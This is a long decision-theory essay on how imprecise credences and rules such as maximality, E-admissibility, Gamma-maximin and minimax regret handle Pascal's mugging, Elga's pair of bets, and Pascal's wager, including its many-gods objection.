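
The two rules can give different verdicts once there is a third option. Suppose two rival muggers, Black and Grey, stop Pascal together. Each promises him 10^18 happy days in exchange for his wallet, which he can't divide between them. He knows that at most one of them is truthful, and that the probability that one of them is truthful is exactly 10^-16, but he has no idea how that probability divides between them. Ellsberg's urn has the same structure, with a known total of blue and yellow marbles in an unknown proportion.

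If Black's share of the probability is s, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, then paying Black is worth 100s − 1 and paying Grey is worth 100(1 − s) − 1.

| Act | s = 0 | s = 1/2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Black | −1 | 49 | 99 |
| Pay Grey | 99 | 49 | −1 |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide whom to pay | 49 | 49 | 49 |

If we set the coin aside, Pascal may keep his wallet under maximality, because keeping it is better than paying Black if Grey has all the probability, and better than paying Grey if Black has it all. Under E-admissibility he may not, because there is no single value of s at which keeping the wallet is at least as good as both payments. At every s, one of the muggers has at least half the probability, and paying that one is worth at least 49 happy days.

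The same thing happens in Troffaes's coin example, where maximality permits the sure payment and E-admissibility excludes it. The muggers show how permissive maximality can be, because the size of the promise doesn't affect its verdict. At s = 0, paying Black loses a day even if he promised 10^100. Pascal would have to give his wallet to a single mugger with a known probability of 10^-16 who promised more than 10^16 days. But when two muggers share that probability in unknown proportions, maximality never requires him to pay, whatever they promise.

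If Pascal lets a fair coin choose between paying Black and paying Grey, he has a one-half chance of paying the truthful one, if there is one, so the plan has an expected value of 49 under every division. Keeping the wallet is now worse than this one plan under every function in the set, so maximality rules it out. Gamma-maximin also rules it out, although without the coin it would have had him keep the wallet, because each payment has a lowest expected value of −1. Schervish and colleagues report Walley's general theorem that maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the options include every random mixture of the available acts and the credal set contains its own boundary.

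Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, reads Walley as thinking it reasonable to assume that such mixtures are available, and objects that if they always were, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. Levi is right that an agent sometimes can't randomise. Still, it is odd if Pascal's duty to hand over his wallet depends on whether he has a coin to toss, and a supporter of maximality has to say something like that.

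Levi argues for E-admissibility without using a coin. One gamble gains $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, a second gamble does the reverse, and the agent may also do nothing. No probability makes doing nothing best, because at even odds either gamble is worth $5. If the gain is instead $45 and the loss $55, both gambles have an expected loss of $5 at even odds, and doing nothing is best. When the probability could be anything, all three options are maximal in both versions, so maximality permits the same choices despite a change that plainly bears on whether to gamble. The offers from Black and Grey illustrate the same point. If they promise only 1.5 × 10^16 days, paying either of them is worth −0.25 at s = 1/2, and E-admissibility allows Pascal to keep the wallet. E-admissibility does not allow this if they promise more than 2 × 10^16 days, but maximality allows it in both cases.

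Under E-admissibility, Pascal may keep his wallet if he meets Black alone, with a probability somewhere between 0 and 10^-16, and likewise if he meets Grey alone. Oddly, if he meets both, he must pay one of them, because the probability functions on which Black isn't worth paying are the very ones on which Grey is. This violates what choice theorists call property γ, the principle that an option acceptable in each of several menus should be acceptable when the menus are combined. Levi accepts the violation. In his view, someone whose probabilities are indeterminate does not judge an act optimal by choosing it, so no inconsistency arises.

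If Pascal also took Levi's optional second step and chose by security, he would have to refuse Black alone and Grey alone, but would have to pay when they came together.

All this relies on his knowing the total. Suppose he knows only that it lies in the standard range from 10^-20 to 10^-16. Then at 10^18 days each, even the coin has a lowest expected value of −0.995, and keeping the wallet stays E-admissible until the promises exceed 2 × 10^20. An agent who knows the combined honesty of two supernatural operators exactly, and knows nothing about either one, is hard to imagine, so for muggings the choice between the rules probably matters less than the literature on it would suggest. (Rival muggers whose claims cancel are another matter.)

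Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree even when every mixture of the options is available, if the credal set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct two sets that differ only in whether they include a single probability function on one edge, under which three gambles tie in expected utility. One of the gambles is E-admissible if that function is included and inadmissible if it is not, while maximality gives the same verdict for both sets. They take this to show that E-admissibility can distinguish credal sets that the other rules treat alike. This advantage is doubtful in Pascal's mugging, where nobody can locate the edge of the range of credences to within a factor of ten.

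### Using the permission

At 10^18 happy days, then, Pascal may pay or refuse, but he has to do one or the other. Suppose the same mugger returns every day with a new offer. Whether the mugger is truthful is a single fact, and Pascal learns nothing between visits, so p is the same each time.

Pascal could choose at random. If he tosses a coin each day, he gives up about fifteen wallets in a thirty-day month, and his chance of refusing every time is about one in a billion. Both rules permit all of these choices. His choices may also combine badly. Suppose the mugger offers 10^17 days on Monday and 10^19 on Tuesday, and Pascal happens to pay on Monday and refuse on Tuesday. Paying on Tuesday instead would have been better under every function in his set, since he gives up one happy day either way.

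A cleverer mugger could make Pascal lose for certain by selling him a transferable claim to the 10^18 days. The claim is worth between 0.01 and 100 happy days to him, so he may buy it for one day and may also sell it back for half a day. If he does both, he loses half a day and gains nothing, and the mugger can repeat the trades.

A second policy is to keep the status quo unless leaving it is better under every function. The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice on this kind of inertia. If Pascal treats keeping his wallet as the status quo, he refuses both promises and threats up to 10^20, whereas the Gamma-maximin agent gives in to threats above 10^16. He also avoids the trade in claims, since he won't buy one for a day, and if someone gave him one he wouldn't sell it for half a day. More generally, he takes only definitely favourable bets, and Schervish and colleagues' result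 that such bets can't add up to a certain loss holds for maximality and E-admissibility as well as for Gamma-maximin.

Of the simple policies, this comes closest to what a defender of imprecise credences wants. Its weakness is that the status quo can change. Suppose the mugger proposes a standing arrangement in which Pascal gives up one happy day a month in return for a promise of 10^21 happy days a month. Pascal must accept. A year later the mugger cuts the promise to 10^17 days. Pascal would have refused this as an original offer, but paying is now the status quo. Cancelling is better under only some functions, so he goes on paying. He can cancel only when the promise falls below 10^16 days. The pickpocket exploited the same weakness in the agent who scores acts by the difference they make.

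### Elga's pair of bets

A well-known argument that rational agents can't have imprecise credences also relies on repeated offers. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent cares only about money, knows from the start that she will be offered A and then B, and knows that her opinion about H won't change in between. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not H is true.

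She needn't take both, since someone who is nearly sure of H expects to do better with B alone. But Elga holds that she must take at least one, because she knows in advance that refusing both leaves her $5 worse off than taking both. An agent with a single credence always takes at least one, because she wants A if her credence in H is below 60 per cent and B if it is above 40 per cent, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions. If her credence instead runs from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet on its own is optional under maximality or E-admissibility, so she may refuse both. Elga thinks this is absurd, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

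Levi doesn't find it absurd. Walley had worried about a similar pair of offers, and Levi answered that an agent who expects both should consider them together and take both, while one who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about.

Black and Grey become a version of Elga's case if Black comes at noon and Grey at one o'clock, each asking for one happy day. As before, the total probability is known to be 10^-16, but how it divides between them is unknown. Paying both is worth 100 − 2 = 98 happy days however the probability is divided, and refusing both is worth nothing. Yet the inert Pascal refuses Black, whose promise may be worthless, and then refuses Grey for the same reason.

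Elga's principle, extended to expected values, would imply that Pascal is irrational to refuse both muggers. This seems to me less damaging than Elga's original objection, because it concerns an expected loss rather than a certain one. Elga's agent is certain to end up $5 short, whereas Pascal is almost certain to end up two happy days better off than if he had paid both muggers. Calling his refusals a mistake assumes that a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 days is worth paying for, which is the point in dispute.

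### Narrowing, planning and foresight

Elga considers several ways for the defender of imprecise credences to forbid refusing both bets, and each has a counterpart in the alley.

The agent could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of her range. This gives Pascal the single credence that the mugging needs, about 5 × 10^-17. At that credence, the standard promise is worth about 49 days more than the wallet, so he pays. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact credence, it is also too thin to fix an exact price.

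Alternatively, an agent's range could narrow whenever she acts. If Pascal pays for a promise of 10^18 days, he discards every function on which paying was a mistake. This leaves the range from 10^-18 to 10^-16, and from then on he must pay for any larger promise. If he refuses, he keeps the range from 10^-20 to 10^-18 and must refuse any smaller promise. His choices are now consistent, but his confidence in the mugger has risen or fallen without his learning anything about him. Elga compares this to becoming confident of rain because one has put on a poncho.

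A plan fixed in advance avoids that problem because it constrains what Pascal does without changing his credences. If one mugger makes him a series of different promises, he can treat each complete plan as a single option. Apart from ties, every E-admissible plan has a cutoff between 10^16 and 10^20 days, and Pascal pays for every promise above it and refuses every promise below it. The same cutoff applies to threats. He may set it at 10^20 and refuse everything up to that point without ever choosing a series that is worse than another under every credence function in his set. He would then act the same way as someone with a single credence of 10^-20.

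Elga's objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused Bet A and now faces Bet B, and in another she is offered only Bet B. Her beliefs and what she stands to win or lose from here on are the same in both. On the planning proposal she must accept B in the first situation but may refuse it in the second. Elga can't see what would justify the difference, and says that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than "Don't break mirrors!" He raises the same objection to the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is permissible. He acknowledges that theorists of resolute choice disagree, because people who keep their plans sometimes do better by their own standards.

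Pascal's plan is easier to defend than Sally's, at least against a single mugger. If he plans to refuse everything up to 10^20, the plan never tells him to do something he would otherwise be forbidden to do. It only stops him from using his permission to pay. The objection applies when he has adopted a lower cutoff, say 10^18, and later would rather keep his wallet.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not shown that every imprecise rule permits refusing both bets. Elga judges each bet separately, but an agent who knows that B is coming should take her later choice into account when she decides about A. To make this foresight possible, Chandler assumes that the agent knows her own credal set, expects to choose rationally later, is certain that her opinion of H won't change, and remembers what she did. He then proves that a Gamma-maximin agent who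 meets these conditions always takes at least one bet.

The proof has two cases, depending on x, the lowest probability she gives to H. If x is above 40 per cent, even the lowest expected value of Bet B is positive, so she takes B after refusing A. If x is 40 per cent or less, the lowest expected value of refusing A is zero or less. The lowest expected value of taking A is at least $5, because she can then add B and guarantee that gain, so she takes A.

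Maximality and E-admissibility fail even this weaker test. In Chandler's counterexample, the credal set contains two functions, one certain that H is true and one certain that it is false, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse B later. On the function that is certain of H, refusing A is worth $7.50 and taking it is worth −$2.50, so refusing A is permissible. When B is offered, the other function makes refusing B permissible too. Chandler claims to have shown only that Elga gives no reason to prefer the stronger test, not that rationality requires the weaker one.

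His reply saves Gamma-maximin but undermines the hope that it would keep muggers away. In the earlier case of Black at noon and Grey at one o'clock, a Gamma-maximin Pascal with foresight knows that if he refuses Black, he will also refuse Grey and end with nothing. He also knows that if he pays Black, he will want to pay Grey, because that makes the total worth 98 days under every division. So he pays both, although he would have refused either alone.

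Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that gives the intuitive answer in Elga's case, but then presents a more complex puzzle that he thinks imprecise agents will find harder to avoid.

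### The forum dispute over maximality

The argument has continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, where it bears on whether anyone can compare acts whose distant effects are very uncertain. In 2026 a contributor reposted Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* there with approval. One commenter answered that the agent should take Bet A, because that guarantees she won't refuse both bets. If she refuses A and can't be sure of taking B, she runs some risk of refusing both. The contributor objected that imprecise credences were supposed to leave A optional. The commenter replied that A is optional when she faces it alone, which she doesn't here. He also asked whether letting a plan settle the matter is any worse than adopting an exact number because it happened to come to mind. That is a fair question for a Pascal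 who said 10^-16 when the mugger pressed him. But in the mugging, the commenter's advice would have Pascal pay Black at noon.

Another complaint is that maximality discards information. In *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, an online exchange from 2024, the critic considers a forecaster whose probabilities run from 10 to 40 per cent. Having no view about which end is nearer the truth, the critic would weigh the two equally and act on 25 per cent. The defender answers that this is an objection to having imprecise credences at all, and asks whether maximality is still objectionable for someone who really has them. That seems a good answer to this critic, because the critic's method is the midpoint rule again.

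It doesn't answer a related worry, which other contributors to the forum have pressed, that the functions at the edge of the range have too much power. Suppose that every function in Pascal's set puts the mugger's honesty above 10^-17, except for one at 10^-20. If the mugger promises 10^18 days, paying is better by at least nine happy days on all the other functions, but that one function is enough to make refusal permissible. Since nobody knows exactly where the range ends, whether that function belongs in the set may be a matter of convention. One could ignore a margin at each end of the range. Cutting the standard range down to 10^-19 to 10^-17 shrinks the optional zone to promises between 10^17 and 10^19 days, which still includes the standard promise. But the evidence doesn't determine the size of the margin either.

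On the other side, a commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* defends maximality by arguing that it only settles whether one option is better than another by one method of comparison, not what is permissible overall. Other reasons can settle that, and nobody needs to weigh the welfare of the whole world to know that kicking puppies is wrong. Pascal might have a similar reason not to pay, such as thinking that he shouldn't reward extortion or that he owes the money to someone else.

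If such reasons count only when the expected values leave the choice open, they protect the agent only up to an offer of 10^20 happy days, and the mugger can offer more. If they can also override a verdict that the agent must pay, he could have appealed to them with a single credence of 10^-16 and didn't need a range of credences.

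## How did imprecise credences fare against Pascal's wager?

Imprecise credences helped only people whose range of credences in God's existence includes zero, and then only under some choice rules. The debate began in 2000, seven years before Yudkowsky introduced Pascal's mugging. Participants also tried rules, such as minimising regret, that give new answers when applied to the mugging.

### The wager's premises

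Blaise Pascal left his argument in unfinished notes, and modern philosophers have rebuilt it in the language of decision theory. A person either wagers for God or declines. Wagering usually means taking up a religious way of life that tends to produce belief, since few people can simply decide to believe. The version that Duncan takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek has three premises:

1. A rational person gives God's existence some positive probability p.
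2. The outcomes have the utilities in the table below, where f1, f2 and f3 may be any finite numbers.
3. A rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Decline | f2 | f3 |

Wagering has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p)f1, which is infinite for every positive p, while declining has an expected utility of pf2 + (1 − p)f3, which is finite. So a rational person wagers, however small p is.

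The promise mugging has the same table as Pascal's wager, with U − c in place of ∞, −c in place of f1, and zeros for f2 and f3. Unlike any sum the mugger can name, an infinite prize exceeds c/p for every positive p.

### Hájek's sceptical agnostic

In *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2000) attacks the first premise. A strict atheist, who gives God's existence a probability of zero, escapes the wager because infinity times zero is zero on the usual convention. But Hájek doubts that many unbelievers are so certain, and thinks more of them may be sceptical agnostics, whose credence ranges from zero up to some positive number b. Pascal's remark that "reason can decide nothing here" seems to support such a range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, it might even support a range from 0 to 1.

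Hájek's argument, as Duncan reports it, takes the probabilities in the range one at a time:

- At a probability of zero, wagering is worth f1 and declining is worth f3.
- At any positive probability, wagering is worth ∞ and declining is worth something finite.

Wagering therefore has an expected utility of ∞ at every positive probability and f1 at zero. The expected utility of declining ranges from f3 to bf2 + (1 − b)f3, so wagering is better at every positive probability. If f1 is at least as large as f3, wagering is also no worse at zero, so the agnostic should wager. If f1 is smaller than f3, declining is better at zero. No verdict then holds for every member of the set, and Hájek concludes that rationality does not require the agnostic to wager.

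He compares this with supervaluation, which counts a vague statement as true only if it is true on every way of making it precise. Pascal wanted his conclusion to hold for every probability function except the strict atheist's. These functions could equally be different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise, though one would normally take them to belong to different people. If one of them is the strict atheist's, it causes the same problem for Pascal's argument as an atheist in his audience.

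The argument needs f1 to be smaller than f3, meaning that a religious life is worse than a secular one if there is no God. Pascal would have denied this. At the end of his notes he promises that the person who wagers will become faithful, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, and will gain by it in this life. If he is right, wagering is better whether or not God exists, so the probabilities don't matter. The mugger can't make this reply, because someone who hands over their wallet gains nothing if the mugger is lying.

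A sceptical agnostic who dropped the one function that assigns zero and kept all the others would have to wager, however small the values those others assign. The range from 10^-20 to 10^-16 gave Bostrom's Pascal some freedom to refuse 10^18 happy days, but it gives none against an infinite reward. Duncan therefore first argues that a range that starts at zero is dogmatic, because no experience could ever raise its lower end. His other reply accepts the range and concerns the rules for making decisions with one.

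### Duncan's choice rules

At Michael Thau's suggestion, Hájek also considered a rule on which one act is definitely better than another only if its lowest expected utility exceeds the other's highest. Duncan tests this rule on two free lottery tickets. Ticket A pays $3,000 with a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and ticket B pays $5,997 with a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1. The expected winnings run from $0 to $2,000 for A and from $1,999 to $5,997 for B. Because the ranges overlap by a dollar, the rule doesn't settle the choice, although almost anyone would take B.

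The example also counts against maximality and E-admissibility. If the two chances can vary independently, some function in the set gives A its highest chance and B its lowest. On that function A is better by a dollar, so both rules permit A.

Duncan proposes to treat the choice as one under "second-order" uncertainty. The agent knows the range but has no probabilities for the different values within it. So she can apply the old rules for choosing without probabilities, using expected utilities where those rules used outcomes. Gamma-maximin is the old maximin rule adapted in this way, and Duncan adapts two others:

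- **Minimax regret.** The regret of an act, at a given probability, is the expected utility the agent forgoes by not choosing the best act there. She chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.
- **Optimism-pessimism.** The agent scores each act by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected utility, with a weight that reflects her optimism, and chooses the act with the highest score.

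Both rules favour ticket B. She could forgo at most $1 by choosing B, but $1,999 or more by choosing A. B also has the higher minimum and the higher maximum.

Under both rules, the sceptical agnostic should also wager. If she declines, her regret is infinite at every positive probability that God exists. If she wagers, her regret is at most f3 − f1, which occurs when that probability is zero. Under optimism-pessimism, the score for wagering is infinite if she gives any weight to the best case.

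Gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, can instead recommend against wagering. Let f1 and f3 be the values of wagering and declining if God does not exist. For an agnostic whose credences in God's existence extend down to zero, the lowest expected utility of wagering is f1, and if God does not punish unbelievers, the lowest for declining is f3. An agnostic who expects a secular life to be better in a godless world therefore declines.

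Punishment changes this. If God makes unbelievers worse off than they would be in a godless world, f2 is below f3, and declining has its lowest expected utility at the upper probability b. When the punishment is infinite, declining has a worst case of minus infinity and the agnostic must wager. When it is finite, she may decline only if

bf2 + (1 − b)f3 ≥ f1, that is, b ≤ (f3 − f1)/(f3 − f2)

The top of the fraction is how bad false belief is, and the bottom is how bad punishment is. If punishment is twice as bad as false belief, the agnostic may decline only if her upper probability is at most 1/2. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is 1/1000.

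The infinite reward no longer appears in this formula because, at a probability of zero, it adds nothing to the worst case for wagering. The remaining condition is the one from the threat mugging, with the cost of false belief in place of c and the cost of punishment in place of T. So if a Gamma-maximin agent's range starts at zero, the fact that one of her probability functions is an atheist's makes no difference when she faces a punishing god or a threatening mugger.

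Duncan thinks the wager fails because of a version of the objection from rival gods, not because of vague probabilities.

### Regret and optimism in the alley

With finite stakes, minimax regret yields an exact rule. Suppose the break-even point lies inside the range, so that aU ≤ c ≤ bU. If Bostrom's Pascal refuses, his largest regret is bU − c, at the upper probability. If he pays, it is c − aU, at the lower probability. He pays when refusing has the larger regret:

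bU − c > c − aU, that is, ((a + b)/2) × U > c

An agent who minimizes maximum regret acts as if his credence were the midpoint of the range. If the break-even point lies outside the range, one act is better at every probability in it, so the midpoint gives the same answer. At the standard values, the maximum regret is 99 happy days for refusing and 0.99 for paying, so he pays. He would also pay when facing a threat of the same size, because regret depends only on the difference in value between the two acts. Elga's objection that thin evidence cannot fix an exact price therefore applies to this rule too, even though the agent doesn't deliberately use the midpoint.

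Duncan also reaches the midpoint another way. He is unsure how to apply the principle of insufficient reason to a range, but suggests spreading evenly spaced probabilities across it and giving each the same weight. They average (a + b)/2 however many there are. The average does depend on the spacing, though. For a mugger, the five values 10^-20, 10^-19 and so on up to 10^-16 might seem more natural. They average about 2.2 × 10^-17, and Bostrom's Pascal would still pay at that probability.

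Optimism-pessimism gives an agent different effective credences for promises and threats. If w is the weight on the best case, the agent treats a promise as if its probability were wb + (1 − w)a, and a threat as if its probability were wa + (1 − w)b. The table shows the resulting break-even points, in happy days, for the standard range.

| Rule | Pays for a promise above | Pays to avert a threat above |
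|---|---|---|
| Optimism-pessimism, w = 0 (Gamma-maximin) | 10^20 | 10^16 |
| Optimism-pessimism, w = 0.01 | 9.9 × 10^17 | 1.01 × 10^16 |
| Optimism-pessimism, w = 0.5 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Optimism-pessimism, w = 1 | 10^16 | 10^20 |
| Minimax regret | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |

If the agent gives the best case a weight of just 1 per cent, he pays for the promise of 10^18 days. He would refuse the corresponding threat only if that weight were above 99 per cent. At any weight between 1 and 99 per cent, he pays in both muggings. Gamma-maximin's refusal of the promise is therefore fragile, because it depends on giving the best case almost no weight.

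Minimax regret has a well-known defect that could work in Pascal's favour, which is that an option he doesn't choose can change his choice between the other two. Suppose a bystander offers him a third option, a bet that gives him 200 happy days if the mugger is lying and takes away 4 × 10^18 if the mugger is truthful. Its expected value is about 200 at the lower probability and −200 at the upper. The largest regrets are now about 201 for paying, 200 for refusing and 299 for the bet, so Pascal refuses to pay. The offer is hardly a good reason to refuse, since the bystander has told him nothing about the mugger.

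Randomising makes less difference. If Pascal can let a chance device decide, he minimises his largest regret by paying with a probability of about 99 per cent, which lowers that regret from 0.99 to 0.98.

### Rinard's defence of the wager

Susanna Rinard starts from the same idea of supervaluation as Hájek and uses it to defend Pascal. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* she applies it to statements about what an agent may do. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the agent's set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every one. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

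Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, finds that the wager succeeds for an agent whose range of credences in God's existence excludes zero, because declining is the worse act on every probability function in the agent's set, but fails for an agnostic whose range includes zero. She then gives three arguments that no rational person's range for a contingent proposition (one that could have been true or false) includes zero. If she is right, replacing exact credences with ranges makes no difference to the wager for anyone rational.

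That conclusion relies on God's existence being contingent. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that most philosophers of religion think God either necessarily exists or necessarily doesn't, which might allow a credence range that includes 0 and even 1. But they doubt that this warrants certainty, because an unproved mathematical conjecture is also either necessarily true or necessarily false, and people shouldn't be certain about it. The existence of a mugger with magical powers seems more clearly contingent, so Rinard's arguments apply better to Pascal's mugging than to Pascal's wager.

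In Pascal's mugging, Rinard's rule divides the offers at the same two points as maximality. Between those points, both acts are permissible under maximality, whereas under Rinard's rule it is indeterminate whether either one is. So under her rule, someone who keeps his wallet when faced with such an offer can't claim that he was definitely entitled to.

The two rules differ more over a series of offers. Rinard's paper counts its handling of Elga's pair of bets as an advantage. Every credence function in the agent's set makes refusing both bets a mistake, so refusing both is determinately impermissible, even if it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either one. The same reasoning applies to Black and Grey when they come one after the other. The inert Pascal refused both, which is determinately impermissible on Rinard's rule.

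### Neiva's five rules

In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva applies five decision rules to the wager, two of which have not yet come up in this report. Under MaxiMax, the opposite of Gamma-maximin, the agent chooses the act with the highest possible expected utility. This is the same as optimism-pessimism with all the weight on the best case. Interval dominance, the most permissive of the five, allows an act if its highest expected utility is at least as great as the lowest expected utility of each alternative. It is close to the rule that Duncan rejected using his lottery ticket example.

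The table's middle columns give Neiva's verdicts, assuming f2 is finite. The last column shows what the same rules imply for the standard promise mugging.

| Rule | Wager, range from a to b with a above zero | Wager, range from 0 to b | Promise of 10^18 happy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Must wager | Depends on f1, f2 and f3 | Refuse |
| MaxiMax | Must wager | Must wager | Pay |
| E-admissibility | Must wager | May wager, and may decline if f3 ≥ f1 | Either |
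| Maximality | Must wager | May wager, and may decline if f3 ≥ f1 | Either |
| Interval dominance | Must wager | May wager, and may decline if its highest expected utility is at least f1 | Either |

The rules agree in the first column because wagering has infinite expected utility under every function, so its value is precise. They disagree in the second because one function values wagering at only f1. Neiva thinks whether f3 exceeds f1 is a question for empirical research on whether religious or secular lives are happier. Pascal's original argument didn't depend on the answer. Neiva regards a range that includes zero as irrational, partly for Duncan's reason, and so treats the first column as the one that matters.

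However, Neiva does not accept Rinard's requirement in every case. An agent who learns evidence E by conditionalizing on it gives E probability 1 from then on, and so gives its negation, which is also contingent, probability 0. A rule against zero probabilities is plausible for an agent's starting opinions, but it conflicts with ordinary learning if it also applies later.

### Tossing a coin for salvation

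Even an agent whose range of credences excludes zero may not have to wager. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) develops Antony Duff's 1986 objection that the wager's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. If someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads, her expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. This mixed strategy therefore ties with wagering outright, as does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* extends the point to someone who ignores the argument and goes for a hamburger, because there is some chance that she will end up wagering anyway. Everything she might do has infinite expected utility, so nothing is uniquely best.

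Bradley Monton has replied that if the coin lands tails, the person is back where she started and has the same reason to toss again. If she keeps tossing, she is practically certain to wager eventually. Robertson answered with a case in which the person instead rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, and wagers if any die lands on one particular face. Her chance of wagering shrinks so fast from one roll to the next that the probability she ever wagers is only 1/2.

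Neiva shows that a range of credences doesn't remove the tie. If every probability in the range is positive, the coin toss has infinite expected utility under every function, so all five rules permit it. Neiva then considers three ways of restoring the wager:

- **A tie-breaker.** George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the act that makes the reward most probable. Neiva thinks that this fails for imprecise agents, because nothing says which probability in the range to use. But the agent needn't pick one. Under every function, salvation is half as probable if she tosses the coin as it is if she wagers outright, so all of them break the tie in the same direction.
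- **Infinite numbers of different sizes.** In the mathematician John Conway's system of surreal numbers, half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. If salvation has the value ω, the simplest such number, outright wagering beats the coin toss under every function, and four of the five rules require it. Interval dominance may still permit the coin. For a range from 10^-20 to 10^-16, the coin toss is worth up to about ω × 10^-16/2, far more than the lowest value of outright wagering, ω × 10^-20.
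- **A finite heaven.** In Neiva's example salvation is worth 20, the credence runs from 0.1 to 0.7, f1 and f3 are both 5, and f2 is 1. Outright wagering is worth between 6.5 and 15.5, and the coin toss between 5.55 and 8.85. Wagering is better at every probability, so again only interval dominance permits the coin.

Hájek's worry about surreal numbers is theological. Pascal held that "unity added to infinity adds nothing to it", which suits a reward that nothing could surpass. In the surreal numbers, ω + 1 is larger than ω, so a heaven worth ω could be surpassed, as could a heaven of finite value.

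The mugger's argument doesn't depend on any such doctrine, because his prize is finite. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is therefore worth exactly half as much as paying. At a credence of 10^-16, that is 49.5 happy days instead of 99. The objection that makes Pascal's argument invalid therefore doesn't apply to the mugger's.

### Replacing the infinite prize with a finite one

Rinard's result that using a range of probability functions makes no difference holds only for an infinite prize. If the prize is finite, functions that all give it a positive probability can still rank the options differently, as those in the standard range do for a promise of 10^18 happy days.

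The summary of Rinard's chapter gives the example of someone who thinks that the probability of God's existence is greater than 0 but less than 1/100, and has no more exact opinion. Her lower probability is zero, but every function in her set gives God a positive probability, so wagering has the higher expected utility on all of them. Now suppose she has the same range for a mugger's honesty. However large a finite sum he names, some function in her set makes his honesty too improbable for the offer to be worth her wallet. When the stakes are finite, maximality and E-admissibility therefore always permit her to refuse, and Gamma-maximin requires her to refuse promises. An infinite promise would oblige her to pay. Her range protects her less against threats, since her upper probability is 1/100 and under Gamma-maximin she would pay to avert any loss of more than 100 happy days.

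Hájek and Jackson describe a finite version of the wager that avoids the puzzles about infinity. Because the audience is finite, there is a smallest positive probability that any member gives to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward will move even that person. A mugger could use the same method on a crowd of people with exact credences. If some of them have ranges, and he wants to be sure of obliging everyone to pay under maximality, he must base his promise on the smallest lower probability in the crowd. He can't do this if even one person is like Rinard's agnostic, because no finite promise is large enough for her.

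## Do rival gods and rival muggers cancel out?

Rival gods and rival muggers cancel out only if refusing is almost exactly as likely as paying to bring the reward, and the more the mugger promises, the closer the two probabilities must be. Imprecise credences relax this condition. If Pascal can't say which probability is greater, no promise can oblige him to pay, although maximality still allows him to.

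### Gods who reward unbelief

Pascal's wager considers a single god, and critics have long replied that there could be others. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, finds this objection in Diderot and Voltaire in the mid-eighteenth century. Diderot objected that an imam could argue in the same way. That alone doesn't help the unbeliever, because if one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, both faiths have infinite expected utility and unbelief has only finite expected utility. The unbeliever needs a god who rewards unbelief, like the "Professor God" in Yudkowsky's post, who admits only atheists to heaven. If that god has any positive probability, unbelief has infinite expected utility too, and the wager gives no reason to prefer belief or unbelief.

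The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the wager add two conditions. A rival god must offer an infinite reward, or the gods who do will outweigh him. The hypotheses about salvation must also be mutually exclusive, because if they share a core of belief that is enough for salvation, a person can adopt that core.

Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, defends a weaker form of the objection. He thinks the usual form proves too much, because it makes the rival god's probability irrelevant so long as it is positive. He gives the example of choosing between a lottery ticket that wins 999,999 times in a million and one that wins once in a million. If the prize is infinite, the tickets have the same expected utility, yet nobody would choose the second.

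Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with a finite number H, which can be as large as the argument needs. Let p_C be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, and p_S the probability of one who saves only non-theists. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than non-theism when

p_C − p_S > f/H

where f is a finite sum that collects the worldly gains and losses. Since H is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero, and the choice depends only on which god is more probable.

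Duncan argues that nobody can tell which god is more probable. The New Testament is some evidence for the god who saves Christians, though he considers it extremely weak. Both gods are very improbable, at most a small fraction of one per cent each, because a perfectly good god would not deny salvation to people for innocent beliefs. But the wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, so non-theists are the ones who follow the evidence. Duncan finds a god who rewards them less appalling, since that god is at least rewarding a virtue. He doubts that anyone can weigh this slight moral advantage against the weak evidence of scripture precisely enough to rank the two.

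He claims that a responsible person won't judge either probability to be greater, and that the wager therefore gives no verdict. He does not claim that the two probabilities are equal. In effect, he extends Pascal's uncertainty about God's existence to what God would reward.

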